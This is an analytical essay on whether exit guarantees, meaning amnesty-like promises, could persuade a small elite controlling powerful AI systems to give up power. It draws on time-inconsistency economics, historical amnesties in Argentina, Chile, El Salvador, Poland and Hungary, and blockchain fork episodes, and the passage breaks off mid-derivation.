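# Technologies that could make exit guarantees for AI-controlling elites self-enforcing

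## What an exit guarantee is and why the promise decays

An exit guarantee is a promise of personal safety, property or remaining influence that people receive in return for giving up power. The recipients have mostly been dictators and military juntas. For example, a general allows elections, and the opposition promises not to put him on trial or take his land. The guarantee is usually part of a wider bargain, called the settlement, which also sets who governs next and by what rules.

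An AI-controlling elite is the small group of people in a government, army or company who decide what the most powerful AI systems do. If such a group gained power and could not be voted out, an exit guarantee would be one way to get it to leave without a fight. No such elite has negotiated an exit, and nobody knows whether one would. Scholars have closely studied how ordinary rulers leave power, and newer research covers automation and political power, but applying their findings to an AI-controlling elite is reasoning by analogy.

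### The order of events

A departing ruler has to carry out his side of the deal first. Once he hands over the army, the police and the treasury, his safety depends on what other people choose to do. An AI-controlling elite would similarly hand over its data centres, its trained models, and the credentials needed to give those models orders.

In 2011 Libya's neighbours and the Western powers urged Muammar Gaddafi to step down and accept asylum. He refused, and his own people killed him after a civil war with some 30,000 casualties. Albertus and Menaldo (2014) argue in *Dealing with Dictators* that his refusal was rational, even though it looks like a terrible mistake in hindsight, because an opposition has every reason to promise a ruler safety and then punish him once he is gone. The politicians who made the deal may win votes by breaking it. Democracy also brings in new people who took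 no part in the deal and feel even less bound by it, and as the years pass after the transition, these newcomers have the strongest motive to prosecute.

Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency. A promise is worth making today, but its maker will gain by breaking it once the other side has acted on it. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed how this arises in everyday government policy. One of their examples is a flood plain. Society does best if nobody builds there, so the government wants people to believe it will never pay for dams and levees. But once houses stand on the plain, it is better to protect them. Builders know this, so they build, and the army engineers follow with the levees. Patents create the same problem, because inventors do the work in return for a promised monopoly, but once the invention exists, the public would gain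 if the state cancelled the patent and let everyone copy the invention.

The formal version has two periods. Let x₁ stand for what private people do in the first period and π₂ for what the government does in the second. People choose x₁ in the light of the π₂ they expect. A government that could bind itself in advance would pick the π₂ at which

(direct effect of π₂ on welfare) + (effect of π₂ on x₁) × (effect of x₁ on welfare) = 0.

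A government that waits until the second period sets only the first term to zero, because x₁ now lies in the past and nothing can alter it. In an exit, x₁ is the ruler's decision to leave and π₂ is the treatment he gets afterwards. His decision is a yes or a no, so the calculus doesn't carry over literally, but the missing term does. It holds the reason for treating him gently, and it drops out on the day he goes. (Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" when it is the best choice at each moment, given what has already happened. In their vocabulary, then, the consistent government is the one that breaks its word.)

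The government in this model wants what its citizens want. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the two economists' Nobel prize, *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), calls it striking that the result requires neither a conflict of aims nor an unforeseen shock. An opposition leader can therefore promise an exit guarantee sincerely and still conclude, a year into office, that the victims deserve a trial and that holding one no longer has a downside. Real exits also involve conflict, since the new government often has good reason to hate the old one.

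### A worked example

Put some numbers on the ruler's choice, on an arbitrary scale. Staying in power is worth 60 to the elite. Leaving is worth 80 if the other side keeps the promise and 10 if it breaks it. Let p be the elite's estimate of the chance that the promise holds. Leaving is then worth 80p + 10(1 − p), and the elite goes only if this comes to at least 60. The condition works out at p ≥ 50/70, which is 5/7, or about 71%. In general the threshold is

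p ≥ (value of staying − value of a broken promise) / (value of a kept promise − value of a broken promise).

So an elite may leave without being certain the guarantee will hold. Larcom, Sarr and Willems (2013), in *What shall we do with the bad dictator?*, note that rulers kept accepting offers of amnesty and asylum after Nigeria had broken its promise to Charles Taylor of Liberia. They suggest that an offer at least buys time and gives the ruler a good chance of never facing prosecution, which can be enough to persuade them to leave.

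The probability p depends on the opposition's incentives after the exit. Suppose the opposition values the three outcomes on its own scale: 20 if the elite stays, 70 if the elite leaves and the promise holds, and 85 if the elite leaves and the opposition then breaks the promise. Before the exit, the opposition would accept 70, but once the elite has left, it can get 85 by breaking the promise. An elite that foresees this sets p at zero, compares 60 for staying with 10 for leaving, and stays. The elite then gets 60 and the opposition 20, although a kept promise would have given them 80 and 70.

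A guarantee is less likely to survive the longer it has to last, because it has to hold every year and under every new government. If it needs a 71% chance of lasting ten years, the risk of breach can be no higher than about 3.3% a year. Ten years might satisfy a seventy-year-old general, but a forty-year-old company founder might want forty, which requires a yearly risk below about 0.8%. These figures treat a late breach as being as bad as an early one, which overstates the damage, but a longer guarantee still requires a lower yearly risk. Raising the value of a kept promise from 80 to 110 lowers the required chance of it lasting from 71% to 50%, but a more generous promise is also more expensive to honour, so whoever has to honour it gains more by stopping.

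Anything that takes more than 15 points off the opposition's reward for breaking its word would help. An arrangement that leaves a party worse off for breaking its promise, or makes breaking it impossible, is called a commitment device. Four kinds of remedy are under consideration for AI-controlling elites: assets held in escrow by a third party who releases them only on agreed conditions, verifiable shared control of computing power, AI systems that enforce the agreement, and outside guarantors, meaning states or bodies that undertake to protect the settlement.

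### The promises elites cannot make

Rulers have the same difficulty with their own promises, and a well-known theory of democracy starts from it. In the model in *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 1999), a rich elite holds all formal power, but the poor can occasionally threaten revolution, when a war or a depression gives them the chance. The elite would like to buy them off with higher transfers, but the threat is usually short-lived, and the poor know that the elite will have no reason to keep paying once it has passed. If society is very unequal, no payment the elite can make during the crisis is large enough to make up for this doubt. So the elite gives the poor the vote, which changes who the median voter is (the one in the middle, whose view decides a majority) and therefore changes future taxes. In his *Nobel Lecture*, Acemoglu (2025) describes this as the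 elite turning the crowd's temporary de facto power into de jure power, the formal right to decide, because no lesser concession would be believable.

An elite that concedes power in this way makes its own promise credible, but it must then rely on the other side's promises. In the same model by Acemoglu and Robinson, the poor, now in the majority, would like to promise the rich low taxes to prevent a coup. They cannot bind themselves to that promise, and where inequality is high the rich may take power back. Acemoglu and Robinson cite Argentina, where universal male suffrage took effect in 1912 and a coup ended democracy in 1930. Democracy returned in 1946, fell in 1955, returned in 1973, fell in 1976 and returned again in 1983. If repression is available, a very unequal society may never democratize, because the elite loses less by putting down unrest than by extending the vote.

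Acemoglu uses the term "political losers" to describe a wider group of cases, in which rulers block a reform that would make society richer. The rulers could in principle take a large enough share of the gains to end up better off. They block the reform anyway because it would also weaken their hold on power, and without power they could not make anyone give them that share. An exit guarantee is an attempt to compensate political losers, so it faces the same problem.

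In the model, the chance that the rich might stage a coup often keeps taxes down in a new democracy. Albertus and Menaldo report a similar argument about soldiers, who can hold a new government to its bargain because they could step in again. Old rulers have thus often relied on force that remained available after they gave up power. An AI-controlling elite that gave up its data centres and models would have very little such force left. It could secretly keep a copy of its best system as insurance, but then it would not have given up power, and the other side would be making concessions for an exit that had not happened.

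Acemoglu and Robinson also discuss ways of shifting resources that need less trust. Land reform and mass education are hard to reverse. They raise what the poor own or can earn, so the majority later wants less redistribution and democracy costs the rich less. Costa Rica after 1948 and Venezuela after 1958 both carried out such reforms and remained democracies, at least until Acemoglu and Robinson wrote. But if the rich see a radical reform coming, they may strike first. Acemoglu and Robinson cite Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973 as examples.

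### What AI changes

All of this theory assumes that rulers need people. Myerson (2019) models this need explicitly. A leader competing for power has to recruit supporters, who worry that he will refuse to pay them once he has won. A leader whom nobody can judge therefore recruits only limited support. He does better if he organises his supporters into a court that could bring him down, because they can then believe his promises. On this account, a ruler accepts checks on himself because he needs followers. It seems to follow that a ruler who could win with machines instead would have much less reason to accept those checks.

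Ordinary citizens have had leverage of their own because they can strike, withhold taxes or refuse to fight. A forum essay, *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, argues that industrialisation made these refusals unusually powerful by gathering workers in cities and making states dependent on mass taxation and mass armies. AI could weaken all three. If production comes to depend mainly on chips, models and electricity, a strike would reduce national output only slightly. If software handles surveillance and autonomous weapons do much of the fighting, governments would rely on fewer soldiers and police officers who could refuse an order. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that running Amazon takes about 1.5 million. Anyone attempting something that large has had to persuade many people that it is at least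 tolerable, but a small group with a large AI workforce might not need to. Governments that drew most of their revenue from AI companies would also lose a selfish reason for keeping their citizens healthy and content.

How far this argument holds depends on why elites gave up power in the past. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews the competing explanations and finds the fear of armed revolt the least convincing, since countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. That counts against a simple reading of Acemoglu and Robinson, although the revolutionary threat in their model does not require private guns, and costly unrest is enough. Von Knebel prefers the explanations that elites needed large citizen armies and educated workers. Automation could reduce both needs, so this account raises much the same worry as Acemoglu and Robinson's. The evidence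 for either account is thin, because modern democracy is young and, as von Knebel admits, the samples are small and full of confounding factors.

There are also reasons to think citizens would keep some leverage. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* concedes that autonomous forces still need supply chains, maintenance and organisation. Cheap autonomous weapons might spread to groups outside the state, and von Knebel notes that appeasing the public would then make sense again. 80,000 Hours also takes seriously the possibility that commercial competition could put comparable systems into many hands.

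In the worked example, the value of staying, 60, is an average. Holding power securely is worth 90, losing it by force is worth nothing, and the elite thinks it has a two in three chance of holding on. If automation raises that chance to seven in nine, staying is worth 70, and the elite will leave only if the promise is at least 86% reliable. At eight in nine, staying is worth 80, and the promise must be completely certain. Above that, no guarantee on these terms can work, however well it is enforced, because the elite prefers staying even to an exit in which the promise is fully kept.

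Automation may also make the new government less likely to keep its promise. If it took over the elite's AI systems, it would need fewer soldiers and officials to govern, or to go after the people who had just left. Former rulers have often had friends in the army and the ministries, but those friends can't protect them if the government no longer depends much on either institution. No one has tested this, but it follows from the same reasoning, and it suggests that AI could both raise the threshold for leaving and lower the odds of the promise holding.

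### When an elite might still negotiate

An elite that expected to win outright would have no reason to bargain, so an exit is plausible only if something makes it doubt the outcome. Doubt has a large effect in the example. If the elite's chance of holding on falls from two in three to one in two, staying is worth 45 and it will accept a promise it thinks is only 50% reliable. A group that is unsure whether its AI systems would perform in a crisis, or obey it at all, could well be in that position.

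Members of the elite may also doubt one another, since they can fall out and each has to consider what the others will do with the same machines. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (2016) offers a model in which ruling elites choose elections as a way to share power among themselves, even when citizens don't threaten to rebel and no redistribution is at stake. If the model is right, citizens' loss of leverage removes one motive for giving up sole control, but elites may still want to share power among themselves. This motive is weaker from the public's point of view because a deal that protects members of the elite from each other need not give anyone else a say.

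Rivals outside the group can have the same effect. A company may face a government with an army, and a government may face other states that would rather fight or sabotage it than live under it. 80,000 Hours expects today's powerful people to resist being displaced and counts this as one reason for optimism. Albertus and Menaldo note that some rulers open exit talks while they are still relatively strong and can shape the terms. An AI-controlling elite that foresaw a stronger rival might also want to make a deal early. An early deal would be better for the public too if automation is steadily increasing what the elite can demand for leaving, because people would still have something to withhold.

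Larcom and colleagues model how bargaining over a dictator's exit can encourage atrocities. Threats to punish are as time-inconsistent as promises to forgive. Other countries threaten to prosecute tyrants to deter them, but will let a tyrant go free to get rid of him if he is doing enough damage. A ruler who understands this may commit more atrocities than he otherwise would, just to make an amnesty worth granting. The model covers killing and repression, not AI. Still, an elite in charge of dangerous AI systems could easily make leaving it in power more harmful, and it would gain more from doing so if the guarantee on offer were more reliable.

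## How earlier exit guarantees held or failed

An exit guarantee of personal safety usually takes the form of an amnesty, a law that stops courts from punishing a class of past acts. Time inconsistency gives a new government reason to revoke an amnesty once the rulers it protects have lost power, and Argentina's first amnesty lasted about three months. But other amnesties in Argentina, Chile and El Salvador kept most of the people they covered out of court for years, and one of them lasted twenty-three years. In each of these longer-lasting cases, either some group could still punish the government for breaking the promise, or the government had its own reasons to keep it.

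### Argentina

A military junta took power in Argentina in 1976, and its forces killed many thousands of people, often by making them disappear. In 1982 it lost a war with Britain over the Falkland Islands, and lost most of its authority as a result. Shortly before the election of October 1983, it granted itself an amnesty. The junta left no constitution of its own and had few defenders in the new Congress, which annulled the amnesty in December. Two years later, a court sentenced two of the junta's leaders, Jorge Videla and Emilio Massera, to life in prison.

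But the officer corps still had troops, and some officers used them once the trials moved down the ranks. In December 1986 Congress passed the Full Stop Law, which set a sixty-day limit on new charges. Judges hurried to beat the deadline and charged hundreds of officers. At Easter 1987 a group of officers mutinied, and in June Congress passed the Due Obedience Law, which presumed that most of those below the senior ranks had followed orders they could not refuse. By the end of 1990 President Carlos Menem had pardoned Videla, Massera and other commanders. The guarantee that lasted in Argentina therefore came after the exit, and the soldiers got it by showing that they could still threaten the government.

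That threat faded quickly. Loyal troops crushed a last mutiny in December 1990, and Menem then cut the military budget and ended conscription. The two laws stayed in force, but they now depended on judges and politicians who no longer had much to fear from the military.

Challengers began with what the laws still allowed. Neither law covered the theft of children, and the junta's men had taken babies from women who gave birth in secret prisons, so a judge was able to order Videla's detention on that ground in 1998. Other courts opened "truth trials", which investigated disappearances but could not punish anyone. Congress repealed both laws in March 1998, but only for the future, so past crimes stayed protected. *The End of Amnesty or Regional Overreach?* (2016) traces the remaining steps. In March 2001 a federal judge, Gabriel Cavallo, declared the laws void in a single case of illegal detention.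 A statute of September 2003 voided them entirely, and the Supreme Court agreed in June 2005, eighteen years after the Due Obedience Law.

Néstor Kirchner became president of Argentina in 2003 with only about 22% of the vote because his rival withdrew before the second round. He was weak enough to need popular causes, and prosecuting the junta's officers may have been one of them. *Persistent or Eroding Impunity?* (Lessa, Olsen and colleagues, 2014) cites a court tally of 439 convictions by May 2013.

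### Chile

General Augusto Pinochet seized power in Chile in 1973. In April 1978 he decreed an amnesty for crimes committed between the coup and March 1978, the period of the worst killing. He lost a plebiscite on his rule in 1988 and handed over the presidency in March 1990, but he kept far more than the Argentine generals had.

Chile returned to democracy under the constitution that Pinochet's regime had written in 1980. Albertus and Menaldo list the protections it gave the old elite, including unelected senators, an electoral system tilted in the elite's favour, and armed forces that chose their own commanders. By law the armed forces also received a tenth of the state copper company's export earnings. Pinochet stayed on as head of the army for eight years. When civilians looked into army payments to his son in 1993, soldiers in combat dress gathered in central Santiago, and the government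 eventually dropped the matter.

Pinochet's position weakened in 1998. In March he retired from the army and became a senator for life, which gave him immunity from prosecution in Chile, but he no longer commanded troops. A recent judicial reform had also retired some of the older Supreme Court judges. On 9 September the court reopened the case of Pedro Poblete Córdova, who had disappeared in 1974. Five weeks later British police arrested Pinochet in London on a warrant from a Spanish judge. Chilean judges had begun to change course before the arrest, although his sixteen months in custody abroad probably made it easier for them to continue. Britain released him in March 2000 because it considered him too ill to stand trial. The Chilean Supreme Court lifted his immunity that August, and judges charged him more than once, but he died in 2006 without a conviction.

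Chile had still not repealed its 1978 amnesty decree in 2014, but by then it gave little protection because the courts had changed how they read it. If the secret police had abducted someone whose body was never found, a judge could treat the kidnapping as still in progress. The crime then continued past March 1978 and fell outside the amnesty. In 2004 the Supreme Court used this reasoning to uphold a prison sentence for Manuel Contreras, the former head of Pinochet's secret police. Two years later the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, whose rulings bind Chile, found the decree incompatible with the region's human rights convention. *The End of Amnesty or Regional Overreach?* notes that in 2014 a UN committee was still asking Chile to repeal the decree and to make sure that the courts continued not to apply it. A guarantee for an AI-controlling elite could fail in the same way if it fixed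 the wording of the settlement but left its opponents to interpret it.

### El Salvador

El Salvador's amnesty is a less pure case of an exit guarantee, because the governing party stayed in office. A twelve-year civil war between the army and left-wing guerrillas ended with a peace agreement in January 1992. On 15 March 1993, a UN-backed truth commission named army officers and several guerrilla commanders as responsible for atrocities. Five days later, the legislature passed a general amnesty. It protected the army, which was giving up its political role, and the guerrillas, who had given up their weapons and become a political party, the FMLN.

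Both main parties thus had members at risk and a reason to leave the law alone. The right governed until 2009, and the FMLN did not repeal the amnesty when it then won the presidency. But in October 2012 the Inter-American Court held that the amnesty could not block prosecution for the massacre at El Mozote, where soldiers had killed nearly a thousand villagers in 1981. In July 2016 the constitutional chamber of El Salvador's Supreme Court struck the law down. The amnesty suited both parties, but that gave the judges no reason of their own to keep it. Prosecutors have moved slowly since. In June 2025 a jury convicted a former defence minister over the killing of four Dutch journalists in 1982.

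### Secret files as insurance

The communist governments of Poland and Hungary negotiated their exit from power in 1989. They offered free elections, and the opposition promised not to punish them. No court or other institution was in place to enforce that promise. In *Captured Commitments*, Nalepa (2010) argues that the communists trusted it, and the opposition kept it after winning, because the secret police had recruited informers among the dissidents. Opening the files would have exposed those informers along with the old regime.

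The economist Thomas Schelling described a similar problem in a kidnapping. A kidnapper would let his victim go if he could be sure of her silence, but her promise is worthless to him unless she gives him proof that she has committed a serious crime. Each can then ruin the other, so both keep quiet. The dissidents were in a stranger position than the victim, because the communists knew what was in the files and the dissidents mostly did not. Nalepa therefore treats the exit as a game of incomplete information, in which one side knows something that affects what the other stands to gain or lose.

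The communists, who know how far the police have infiltrated the opposition, move first and decide whether to stay in power or offer elections in return for an amnesty. The opposition sees the offer and revises its guess about how far it has been infiltrated. After winning the election, it decides whether to honor the amnesty or open the police files.

It is easiest to work backwards from that last decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that breaking the promise brings the opposition a gain of 15 if its ranks are clean, as in the earlier example, and a loss of 25 if they are full of informers. Let q be the chance it gives to being full of informers. Opening the files is then worth

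15(1 − q) − 25q = 15 − 40q,

so the opposition keeps its promise whenever q is at least 3/8.

If half of all communist governments face a heavily infiltrated opposition, and all of them offer elections, the opposition learns nothing from the offer and q stays at 1/2. Opening the files is then worth −5, so the opposition keeps its promise. It does so even when the files are almost empty, because it can't tell that the communists are bluffing.

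If only one government in five faces a heavily infiltrated opposition, and all of them make the offer, opening the files is worth 15 − 8 = 7 to the opposition, so it breaks its word. The promise can survive only if many of the governments with thin files stay in power, because the communists' willingness to leave is then evidence that the files are dangerous to the opposition. If no more than five in twelve of the governments with thin files make the offer, an opposition that receives one should put q, the chance that it is heavily infiltrated, at 3/8 or higher and leave the files shut.

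Polish politics gave the opposition reason to worry. In June 1992 the interior minister sent parliament a list of alleged informers that included President Lech Wałęsa, the former leader of the Solidarity movement, and parliament dismissed the government that night. In Czechoslovakia, Nalepa's third case, parliament had already passed a strict law in 1991 on lustration, the screening of people in public life for past ties to the old regime or its secret police. Gonzalez-Ocantos (2024), reviewing Nalepa's work, describes the degree of infiltration as the centre of her theory of when such measures pass.

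The insurance weakened as new parties and younger politicians arrived who had nothing in the secret police files. Hungary passed its first screening law in 1994. Nalepa (2010), in *Skeletons in the closet*, also examines why some of these laws passed while the communists' successors held power. Hungary's parliament had an ex-communist majority when it passed a further law in 1996, and ex-communists dominated the Polish lower house that passed a screening law in 1997. The Polish law was mild. Candidates had to declare whether they had worked for the secret police, but those who admitted it could still stand. Ex-communists who expected to lose the next election may have preferred to write a mild law themselves before their opponents wrote a harsh one.

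Other things restrained the winners too. Soviet troops were still stationed in both countries in 1990, and Poland's first non-communist prime minister, Tadeusz Mazowiecki, had said he wanted to draw a thick line under the past. The police also destroyed some of their files, which makes it hard to measure infiltration and to say how much of the restraint came from fear of exposure.

When both sides have committed crimes, as in El Salvador, violence can serve the same purpose as files. A strong international court can then upset the deal because it has no secrets to protect. Nalepa and Powell (2016) argue in *The Role of Domestic Opposition and International Justice Regimes in Peaceful Transitions* that such a court can deter a dictator from leaving when the opposition he has faced was relatively violent and ready to promise him amnesty.

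An AI-controlling elite might hold similar files, since whoever runs a widely used AI system could have records of what politicians and activists asked it. No one has studied this case. If the elite kept those records after leaving, it could use them to blackmail the new government, and the public might reasonably refuse to accept that.

### The fates of 113 dictators

Case studies cannot show how often exit guarantees work. Albertus and Menaldo studied transitions to democracy between 1875 and 2004. Their main sample contains the last dictator before each of 113 transitions. They record whether he suffered exile, imprisonment or death within a year of losing office, and whether the new democracy began under a constitution written during the dictatorship, as Chile's did.

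Of the 113, 19 met one of these fates. They included 5 of the 54 who left an inherited constitution in place (about 9%) and 14 of the other 59 (about 24%). The difference is 15 percentage points in a simple statistical model, and 19 points when Albertus and Menaldo control for the country's income, growth, population and civil wars, and for the leader's record in international conflicts. The result also holds when they control for how the dictator took power, how long he ruled and how old he was, and in a wider sample of 145 leaders who held office in the last year before democracy.

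A strong dictator may get both a favourable constitution and a safe retirement without the one causing the other, so Albertus and Menaldo use instrumental variables to test for a causal effect. This method relies on factors that make an inherited constitution more likely but affect the dictator's fate in no other way, and it uses only the variation in constitutions that those factors predict. Their two factors are the age of the state and whether the legislature had real power under the dictatorship. Going from the lowest to the highest score on state age raises the chance of an inherited constitution by 65 percentage points, and an effective legislature raises it by 21. Dictators whose constitutions survive for these reasons still fare better.

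They also point out that stronger leaders are not always safer. Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines and Hastings Banda in Malawi were powerful, but they left no such constitution and were punished. B. J. Habibie in Indonesia was weak but left one and stayed safe.

This answer is only partly convincing. An old state with a working legislature may also have calmer politics and more cautious courts, which could protect a former ruler directly. Albertus and Menaldo control for political instability, and their two instruments pass a consistency test, but two instruments with the same flaw could also pass. The estimates are also suspiciously large. In the main instrumental model, an inherited constitution cuts the probability of punishment by 91 percentage points, and among longer-serving dictators the cut exceeds 100, which is impossible. The results support the direction of the effect, but 15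 to 19 points is a more believable size.

The one-year limit matters even more for anyone choosing whether to leave. Albertus and Menaldo adopted it so that they would not count punishment for things a leader did after leaving. But it means their data count Pinochet as having escaped punishment, although British police arrested him eight years after he gave up the presidency. In a separate test, former dictators lived longer under inherited constitutions, but a long life does not rule out prison or indictment.

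A new democracy may respect a constitution that its enemies wrote for several reasons. Changing it takes a large coalition, and the army knows which breaches to resist. A government that ignores the clauses it dislikes invites others to ignore the rest. Inherited constitutions are associated with armies about a third larger, and they raise the chance of proportional representation by 22 percentage points, which helps a defeated elite keep seats in parliament. In Bulgaria, the former communists held only 44% of the seats, yet they got the government to drop corruption charges against their former leader Andrey Lukanov.

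The political scientist Barbara Geddes was much more doubtful about such pacts. In a 1999 article quoted in *A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar* (Fearon and Francois, 2026), she wrote of departing dictatorships that "much of their bargaining power disappears the minute they leave office". She accepted that constitutional guarantees may have hastened some transitions, but thought them usually unenforceable afterwards, and noted that some had gradually lapsed or broken down. Much of her disagreement with Albertus and Menaldo is about how long guarantees last, since one can protect a dictator through the dangerous first year and still lapse a decade later.

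Fearon and Francois come closer to Geddes on the value of written guarantees. They argue that a new government could declare an inherited constitution illegitimate, so the old elite is safe only if it directly controls some source of income that the government would have to seize by force. Chile's copper money fits that description. So do Myanmar's military conglomerates, which profited with their partners from new foreign investment. The generals' 2008 constitution also gave soldiers control of three ministries and a quarter of the seats in parliament, enough to block any amendment. The opposition won the 2015 election and formed a government, but after it won again in 2020, the army took power back in a coup. The strength the generals had kept to protect themselves also allowed them to end the settlement.

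### Which challenges wear an amnesty down

Lessa and colleagues collected 63 amnesties for abuses by state agents, which 34 countries in transition enacted between 1970 and 2011, and 161 legal challenges to them. Some challenges removed or weakened an amnesty, while in others a court upheld it. Lessa and colleagues attribute the difference to the behaviour of civil society, international bodies, the president or government, and leading judges, with the effect of all four depending on time.

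In Argentina all four eventually pushed in the same direction, but in Brazil they did not. Brazil's Supreme Court upheld the 1979 amnesty in April 2010. The Inter-American Court ruled against Brazil that November, but a kidnapping prosecution that relied on the same reasoning as the Chilean cases stalled in 2012. Uruguayan voters kept a 1986 amnesty in referendums in 1989 and 2009. Parliament restored prosecutions in 2011 after a ruling from the Inter-American Court, but Uruguay's Supreme Court struck down parts of the new law in 2013.

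A framework with four actors and time can fit most outcomes after the fact, so it would be hard to predict with it when a particular amnesty will fall. It does explain why one strong challenge is often not enough to end an amnesty. International rulings had much more effect where local judges and presidents wanted to act on them. Lessa and colleagues also find that some impunity usually remains after an amnesty falls. For example, Chile held Contreras in a special prison for military convicts.

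Amnesties may still work in some places. *The End of Amnesty or Regional Overreach?* finds a move in South America away from broad, unconditional amnesties for dictatorships, but little evidence that the rest of the world is following. Negotiators of both the International Criminal Court's 1998 statute and the 2006 convention on enforced disappearance proposed banning amnesties, but states could not agree, and neither treaty mentions them.

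### How long the supports lasted

| Guarantee | What held it up | When that weakened | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, amnesty of 1983 | Very little after the military defeat | Before the exit | About 3 months |
| Argentina, laws of 1986 and 1987 | Fear of mutiny | From 1990 | About 14 years to the first ruling that voided them, 18 to the last |
| Chile, decree of 1978 | Pinochet's army command, the 1980 constitution, sympathetic judges | 1997 to 1998 | 8 years from the exit to the first serious breach, 14 to the Contreras ruling |
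| El Salvador, amnesty of 1993 | Both main parties had members at risk | When courts outside the bargain took it up | 23 years |
| Poland and Hungary, promises of 1989 | Fear of the secret files | Early to mid-1990s | 5 to 8 years, followed by screening laws |

An amnesty can last longer than the threat that produced it. The Argentine army had lost most of its power to frighten governments a decade before Judge Cavallo's ruling, but the laws survived in the meantime because someone had to make the effort to undo them. In Chile the delay was much shorter, and the courts acted within months of Pinochet's retirement. A departing elite could not count on a long delay, because its length depended on judges and politicians who had not yet taken office.

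Among these cases, shared guilt sustained a guarantee the longest, and it did so without soldiers on standby. It worked in El Salvador while the two wartime parties dominated politics, but it would do little for an elite whose opponents had no crimes of their own to hide. Five promises are too few to rank the different kinds of support with any confidence. Guarantees can also last longer than these did, since Brazil's amnesty was more than 30 years old when the Supreme Court upheld it.

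Pinochet was 74 when he left the presidency, and he died before any court convicted him. But an Argentine lieutenant who was 25 in 1977 was only 53 when the Supreme Court removed his protection. No guarantee in the table lasted close to the forty years that a young company founder might want.

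## What self-enforcement requires

Economists call an agreement self-enforcing when, for as long as it runs, every party expects to lose more than it would gain by breaking it. Argentina's later amnesty laws and El Salvador's amnesty were safest while the people who could have undone them expected this. To make an exit guarantee for AI-controlling elites self-enforcing, a device would have to ensure that future governments always expect to lose more than they would gain by revoking it, which automatic execution alone doesn't do.

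### Three ways to hold people to an agreement

Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, considers parties who each decide alone whether to continue an agreement. A party stops if and only if its gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of continuing. No court or other outsider decides whether anyone has broken the terms or what damages are owed. Telser (1987), in a later chapter with the same title, adds that the injured party can respond only by ending the agreement. For example, a shop that receives bad goods can stop buying from the supplier. The supplier sends good goods if the shop's future orders are worth more to him than what he would save by cheating.

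External enforcement relies on a third party, such as a court that can seize the supplier's assets. A self-executing agreement runs automatically, with no further decision by the parties. For example, a program could hold the shop's money and release it to the supplier when a scanner registers the delivery.

Suppose a new government promises a departing company founder a yearly pension. The promise is self-enforcing if the government pays because it still needs his help to run the AI systems, and he would withdraw that help if the money stopped. A foreign court could instead enforce the promise from outside by seizing government property abroad. The promise is self-executing if a program sends him the money each year from an account the government has already funded.

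North's *Institutions and Credible Commitment* describes two kinds of credibility distinguished by the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle. A commitment has motivational credibility if the person who made it will still want to honour it when the time comes. It has imperative credibility if he can't do otherwise, because someone will force him or because he has given up the ability to choose, as Ulysses did when his crew tied him to the mast. Courts and automatic programs are both meant to provide imperative credibility. But Ulysses stayed tied only because his sailors ignored his pleas. Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, writes that "at some level all enforcement is self-enforcement", because the enforcers have incentives too. Economists usually leave those incentives out, which does little harm in studying ordinary commercial disputes. They matter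 more for an exit guarantee, which has to hold against a government that may be able to replace the judges.

### Code that ran without binding anyone

In 2016 investors put about $150 million into The DAO, a venture fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger copied across many computers, and programs on it can move money without anyone's approval. An attacker used a flaw in the fund's program to divert much of the money. The program had done what its code allowed, but most of Ethereum's users refused to accept the result. Ethereum's co-founder, Buterin (2016), reports in *Hard Fork Completed* that a software change in July moved about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, into a contract from which investors could reclaim it. Roughly 85% of miners, whose computers add new entries to the ledger, adopted the change.

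A minority kept the old ledger running. The original contract had executed exactly as written on that ledger, and the attacker's withdrawals still stood, but most people had left. Six days later, Buterin (2016) announced in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that the foundation behind Ethereum would put its resources into the new ledger.

Something similar happened in May 2025 on Sui, a newer blockchain, after hackers took money from an exchange called Cetus. Part of the money was frozen in two of the hackers' accounts. The Sui Foundation organised a vote on moving it without the account holders' signatures. Votes were weighted by deposits, known as stake, and operators with 90.9% of the stake voted yes. The resulting change let another address act for the hackers' accounts in exactly two transactions, which sent the money to a wallet that needs four of six keys to open. The trade publication The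 Defiant put the sum at $162 million and compared the vote with The DAO.

Returning stolen money is easy to support, and both decisions had very large majorities behind them, so neither case shows that networks would readily cancel a lawful payment. Still, a departing elite might be as unpopular as a thief, and a government that wanted its money back could put far more pressure on a network's operators than Cetus could. A program can also carry out only the parts of a guarantee that it controls, so it can pay someone a pension but can't prevent their prosecution.

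### When a breach stops paying

Let G be what the new government gains by breaking its promise, L what it loses if someone detects and punishes the breach, and r the chance of that happening. The government keeps the promise if

r × L ≥ G.

Suppose the gain is 30, twice the gain in the earlier example, because the government can now seize the elite's wealth as well as put its members on trial. If r is 0.75, the loss must be at least 30/0.75, or 40. A loss of 35 is larger than the gain but still too small, because one breach in four goes unpunished and the expected loss is only about 26.

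The chance r equals the probability that someone detects the breach multiplied by the probability that the punisher then acts. For example, r is 0.75 if those probabilities are 90% and five in six. If the punisher becomes half as likely to act, r falls to 0.375 and the loss has to double to 80.

Gains from a breach also vary from year to year. If the gain is 10 in a quiet year and 50 before an election, it averages 30, but a loss of 40 won't prevent a breach in the election year. Preventing one then would take a loss of about 67.

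A penalty deters the government only through the government's own estimates of r and L, so a penalty it doesn't know about has no effect. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if its leaders were dead or unable to act. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, finds it inexplicable that Soviet leaders barely mentioned Perimeter to outsiders, since the secrecy made it much less useful as a deterrent.

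### Repeated dealings and a single handover

When two parties keep dealing with each other, the loss can simply be the end of the relationship. Say that the agreement is worth v to the government every year. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, gives the weight of a benefit that arrives next year compared with the same benefit today. From next year on, the agreement is worth

δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1 − δ).

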